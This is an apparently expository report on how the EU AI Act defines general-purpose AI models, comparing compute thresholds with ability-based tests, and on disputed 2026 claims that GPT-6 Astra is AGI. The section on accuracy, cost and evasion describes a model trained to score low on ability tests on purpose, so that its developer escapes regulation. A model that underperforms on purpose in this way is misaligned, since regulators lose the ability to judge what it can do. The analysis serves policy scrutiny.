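Burden and colleagues reject average accuracy across benchmarks as a measure of competence, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easily their answers can be guessed. Comparing a model with the average person doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people average 50% on each of two tests. Everyone scores exactly 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that scores 37.5% on both reaches three quarters of the human average, but it does worse than everyone on the first test and outscores more than a third of people on the second.

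They would instead calibrate the difficulty levels so that one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and so on. Checking a level 5 question directly would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest either estimating the highest levels from results on easier questions or recruiting specialists. The choice of people also matters, because scientists would find many of the questions easier than the general public would.

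On this scale, a model at level 4 succeeds half the time on questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer. People ordinarily say that a reliable bookkeeper or translator works competently, so this would be a very demanding reading of "competently". The calibration is still only a proposal, and the results below use ADeLe's original levels.

### How the threshold changes the result

Burden and colleagues applied several rules to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models came from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. Counting from the published averages gives these results:

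| Minimum average | Models that qualify | Models that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three weaker models |
| 3.0 | 8 | Llama 3.2 11B, DeepSeek distilled 1.5B |
| 3.5 | 8 | None |
| 3.75 | 5 | Llama 3.2 90B, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek distilled 7B |
| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek distilled 14B |
| 4.5 | 1 | o1-mini, DeepSeek distilled 32B |

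Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 therefore cuts the number of general-purpose models from eight to one. The type of average hardly matters. GPT-4o has an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84, and the gaps are similarly small for the other models because their abilities are fairly even. At every threshold in the table, the same models qualify under all three averages. The type of average can change which models qualify at thresholds between those in the table. At 3.6, for example, Llama 3.2 90B qualifies on its arithmetic mean of 3.63 but not on its harmonic mean of 3.58.

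Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively consider general, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's published average is just below 4.0, so it would fail. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, would not, probably because the framework leaves out ADeLe's five knowledge scales, on which larger models clearly do better. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails even at 2.5, although Uuk and colleagues had listed the ChatGPT of 2023 as a general-purpose system.

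The alternative to an average is a pass rule, which requires a minimum score in a certain number of domains. Suppose a model scores 4.2, 4.1, 4.3 and 3.2 in the four domains and the threshold is 4.0. The model passes if the rule requires three domains but fails if the rule requires all four. It also fails on its average, which is 3.95.

Four of the 15 models have a published average of at least 4.0. A model that scores at least 4.0 on every ability must also average at least 4.0, so at most four models can pass the strictest rule at that level. Each of those four must also have at least one score of 4.0 or higher, so at least four models pass a rule that requires 4.0 on only one ability. Burden and colleagues found that changing the required number of abilities by one could change the status of several models. For this test they counted six scores, splitting language into understanding and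 expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, which gave those two domains twice the weight of the others.

They suggest, as one possible rule, that a model should have to pass three of the four domains, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. They leave the final rule and threshold to the authorities, but recommend adjusting the threshold as models improve. If regulators did this, a model could lose its legal status as general-purpose even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

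### The Commission's test: computing power and output

The European Commission decided that listing the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do wasn't feasible. Its July 2025 guidelines instead use two criteria that a provider can easily check. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language the most importance because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

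The threshold comes from recital 98's billion parameters. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. With a billion parameters, a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-2 falls far short. Its 40 gigabytes of text contain roughly 10 billion tokens, so it would need more than a thousand passes through the data. Two of the Commission's unnamed examples show how far compute and size can diverge:

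| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Over a billion parameters? | Over 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | No | Yes |

The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it because several of its smaller examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider representative. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the draft also treated a model above the threshold as general-purpose unless the provider could show otherwise, whereas the final version calls the test only "an indicative criterion". In July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at or above the new threshold and 126 more that might be.

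Exceptions apply in both directions. A model above the line is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and one below it can still qualify if it turns out to be general. The Commission gives examples of narrow models with 10²⁴ FLOP of training, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Why it is not general-purpose |
|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | Wrong type of output, narrow tasks |
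| Models weather or physical systems | Wrong type of output, narrow tasks |
| Transcribes speech | Narrow tasks |
| Reads text aloud | Narrow tasks |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Narrow tasks |
| Writes songs from a prompt | Narrow tasks |
| Makes sound effects, with poor speech | Narrow tasks |

The exceptions require someone to decide what counts as a narrow set of tasks, which is the question the Commission wanted to avoid. The guidelines count generating images from text as potentially a wide range of tasks, because the images can show so many things. But they treat generating songs from text as narrow, even though songs can also be about almost anything. A regulator could reasonably call either of these one task or many.

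The Commission also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming its provider. That is five times the threshold for a new model and enough training to add many tasks.

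### Accuracy, cost and evasion

The Joint Research Centre framework is closer to the wording of the law because it measures what models can do. Compute is a rougher guide to capability. Burden and colleagues gave a distilled model with 7 billion parameters an average of 3.68, slightly above the 3.63 of a Llama model with 90 billion. But their framework covers only four abilities, and the ADeLe questions cannot test an image generator, which recital 99 suggests can be general-purpose. The Commission's test can easily be applied to image generators. Frontier language models pass both tests comfortably, so the choice of test mainly affects small and specialised models.

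Compute is much cheaper to check. A provider can estimate it before training starts by multiplying three numbers, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The framework requires a finished model, secure tests and a controlled environment. Calibrating it against people would add a large one-off cost. With 100 questions for each of the four domains and 30 people per question, researchers would need 12,000 answers. Small companies would find this hard to arrange, but a public body could do it once for everyone.

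Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but one that wants to avoid regulation could try to evade either test by training its model to fail. Strict averages make this easier because one low score reduces them sharply. A model that scores 4.5 on three domains and deliberately gets 1.0 on the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 3.6 but a harmonic mean of only 2.4. Strict averages are useful for checking a company's claim that its system is general, because they expose weaknesses, but in regulation a deliberate weakness could let the developer of a capable model avoid its legal duties. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing to prevent deliberate failure, but don't show that it would work.

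Providers can get around the compute test by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, because they don't have to count the compute that went into the larger model. A model with a billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of that output would take only 6 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose, but only after someone had tested what it could do.

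Regulators also have to trust providers' figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify these figures, including those for compute. Compute and ability tests would work better together, with compute as an easy first check and ability tests for disputed cases. The Commission has left room for this by saying it may consider benchmarks in future.

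### Changes in 2026

The legal definition has not changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies. Enforcement changed more. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

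As of October, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Moës, who proposed the standard test of generality, is now vice-chair of the Act's Scientific Panel, which can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risks. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and how the companies had responded, but not whether the models were general enough for the law to apply.

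## GPT-6 Astra and the claims of general intelligence in September 2026

Frontier language models easily pass the European Commission's test for a general-purpose model. In September 2026 two technology executives made a much stronger claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Testers had published Astra's results on more than 30 tests of ability, but people who looked at these results disagreed about whether the claim was true.

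### The claims and Marcus's reply

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

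Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. He had also said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026), so he evidently thought earlier models had met his standard.

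Neither man named a test or a passing score, and neither of OpenAI's two definitions of AGI includes one. The definition in its charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the other to systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, the AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson asked which humans the systems in the second definition had to be smarter than, at what, and with what tools and memory. Anyone testing the claim would have to answer those questions first.

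Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Offering such a list is slightly at odds with Marcus's earlier essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argues that success on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The two positions are compatible if passing all ten tasks would be strong evidence but not proof, but then passing them would not settle the argument.

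### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on general intelligence, compared Astra's record with the tests researchers had proposed for AGI. Its report of 10 September, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), found that no test was generally accepted and that the evidence on the proposed ones was patchy.

Astra's best result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where it needed fewer moves than people usually do. For two older tests, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests on the society's list require more than a language model. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee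 in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot.

Using results from earlier models assumes that a new model can do everything its predecessors could. That assumption is likely to hold for conversation, but it isn't safe in general. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than the model it replaced on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

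The society was careful not to credit Astra with other OpenAI models' work. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's systems together did both tasks, but only putting the proof into checkable form is evidence of Astra's abilities.

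### Rating performance and breadth separately

The society's list also includes Levels of AGI, in which Morris and colleagues rate breadth and depth separately. They call a system general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so Astra's inability to make coffee would not count against it.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so its rating depends on what percentage counts as "most". Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks, falls between the 50th and 90th on another 30%, and is below the median on the remaining 10%. If "most" means half of all tasks, the model is an exceptional AGI. If it means 80%, the model is a competent AGI. If it means 95%, the model is an emerging AGI, the level below competent.

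Astra's launch results aren't enough to place it in this scheme, because most have no human baseline. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, but an evaluator can't convert that into a percentile without knowing what skilled office workers would score.

### Ten tasks and a bet

The list that Marcus cited comes from a bet. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that AI would win if it could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, with the money going to charity. Both agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They grouped the tasks by the level of human ability required:

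| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

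The AGI Society calls these tasks "substantially different", but Marcus and Brundage gave no rule for deciding when two tasks differ. They chose the tasks from lists Marcus published in 2023 and 2024, and left out physical tasks, partly to keep the bet from depending on advances in hardware. They describe the novel task as similar to the film task, and the book and screenplay tasks are also close. Merging each pair would leave eight categories. A system that failed only at video games and scientific discoveries would pass eight of the ten original tasks and win the bet, but only six of the eight merged categories, or 75%.

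The bet is also fairly generous about what counts as one system. It rules out ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks but allows some tailoring, with a guideline of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. This is stricter than AlphaZero's use of a separate network for each game, but it doesn't require one finished model to do all ten tasks.

Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks demand superintelligence. The objection is fair if the list is used as a definition of AGI, because by Marcus and Brundage's own grouping an ordinary adult could be expected to do four of the ten tasks, and hardly any expert could do eight. Forrester also noted that Marcus had helped write another definition of AGI, under which GPT-5 scored 57%. The verdict on Astra depended more on the criteria than on the model. Forrester's own definition consists of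 learning, collaborating and building tools, and by that standard it declared Astra an AGI, though one that was "just barely competent".

There is evidence of progress on some of the ten tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training data ended. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but the amended rules suggest testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all of them.

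### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, thinks AI systems should be judged by how efficiently they acquire new skills rather than by a list of the skills they already have. His reason is that, with enough training or programming, a developer can produce skill at almost any chosen task, as IBM did for chess with Deep Blue. The foundation he co-founded would call a system an AGI only if it could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do.

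ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The games rely only on basic knowledge that everyone has. About 500 members of the public tried them before the launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

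A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what a typical person achieves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Earlier models had done very badly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the private games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember.

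With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness used OpenAI's own settings, which kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized long sessions instead of cutting them off. The settings mattered more than how much the model reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
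|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard approach made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game again after every move, because the harness discarded its reasoning. Eventually the model could no longer see its earliest moves either. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

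OpenAI's settings seem fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each gets the same minimal help. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase. At a competence bar of 70%, Astra passes ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings and fails with the standard harness, so a count of what it can do should state which was used.

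Other companies' models can also improve a great deal with a better harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the ordinary test but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, according to The Next Web. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from the software around them.

With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence of efficient learning as measured by the number of actions, but Astra was not cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would have paid people for roughly 1,470 attempts at the testers' basic rate of about $12.78 per game.

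ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real situations, while its definition of AGI covers "any skill a human can" acquire. Evaluators who use Chollet's approach therefore still have to choose which tasks to test. To apply the whole definition, they would have to test how quickly a system learns a language, a trade or the habits of a new office, as well as puzzles.

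### What a "general" index contains

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score, which people often use to rank models. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, with nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Test | Weight | Leader in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Office projects with many files (AA-Briefcase) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
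| Knowledge work | Automating business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | Questions about long documents (GDP.pdf) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | Changes to real software projects (FrontierCode 2.0) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Work at a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Research at a command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
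| Science | Research-level physics (CritPt v2) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | Factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers (AA-Omniscience) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| General | Very hard expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Tests of programming or command-line work carry 40% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. The index has no test of translation, fiction, teaching or remembering something from a week earlier. Artificial Analysis describes it as mainly an English-language text index, and tests images, speech and other languages separately. The selection is reasonable for companies choosing a model for technical or office work, but the index applies the word "general" to only two sets of difficult questions.

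Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Astra came second with 57. Astra did better in science, and it would lead if that category counted for half the total instead of a quarter, with the other three sharing the rest equally.

The index's contents also change quickly. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1 at its launch. The next day Artificial Analysis removed a set of graduate-level science questions because leading models had saturated it, and version 5 dropped three more tests, including the index's version of GDPval. Astra's score of 57 in October therefore doesn't mean the model had become worse.

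### Strong and weak areas

Averages like these hide how uneven a frontier model still is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's launch scores by area, and these are the highest and lowest in six of them:

| Area | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Finding items on a screen, 92.7% | Agents' Last Exam, 59.3% |
| Professional work | Computer-aided design, 95.9% | Internal data science tasks, 40.9% |
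| Coding | DeepSWE, 74.1% | FrontierCode, 53.3% |
| Academic | FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% | Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% |
| Science and health | HealthBench Professional, 63.4% | GeneBench Pro, 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench, 100% | ExploitBench with recent flaws, 39.0% |

With a passing score of 70%, Astra passes five of the six areas, a breadth of 83%, if the evaluator uses the test in each area on which Astra scores highest, and none if the evaluator uses the one on which it scores lowest. An evaluator who chose one test per area could therefore report that Astra passes anywhere from zero to five areas. The tests differ in difficulty, so the low scores don't all reveal equally serious weaknesses.

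Both cybersecurity scores come from nearly the same task, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI built the second test from flaws of the previous three months, in case models had learned about the older ones in training. The recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Either way, a perfect score on the original test didn't mean Astra had mastered the task.

Some of the published figures also changed after release. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five changed scores. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so whether it met an 80% threshold would have depended on which version of the page was used.

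The leading models shared some weaknesses in the October results. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. The best model on GDP.pdf gave a fully correct answer only a third of the time, although that test gives no credit for an answer that misses even one requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has added to its Gemini 4 series, so the October rankings are already out of date.

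Lasting memory is harder to assess. Forrester notes that what Astra learns in an ARC game disappears when the run ends. But OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long programming job, which could let it pass some tests of recall. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround for a missing ability, while Burnell and colleagues would count it as part of the system they were testing.
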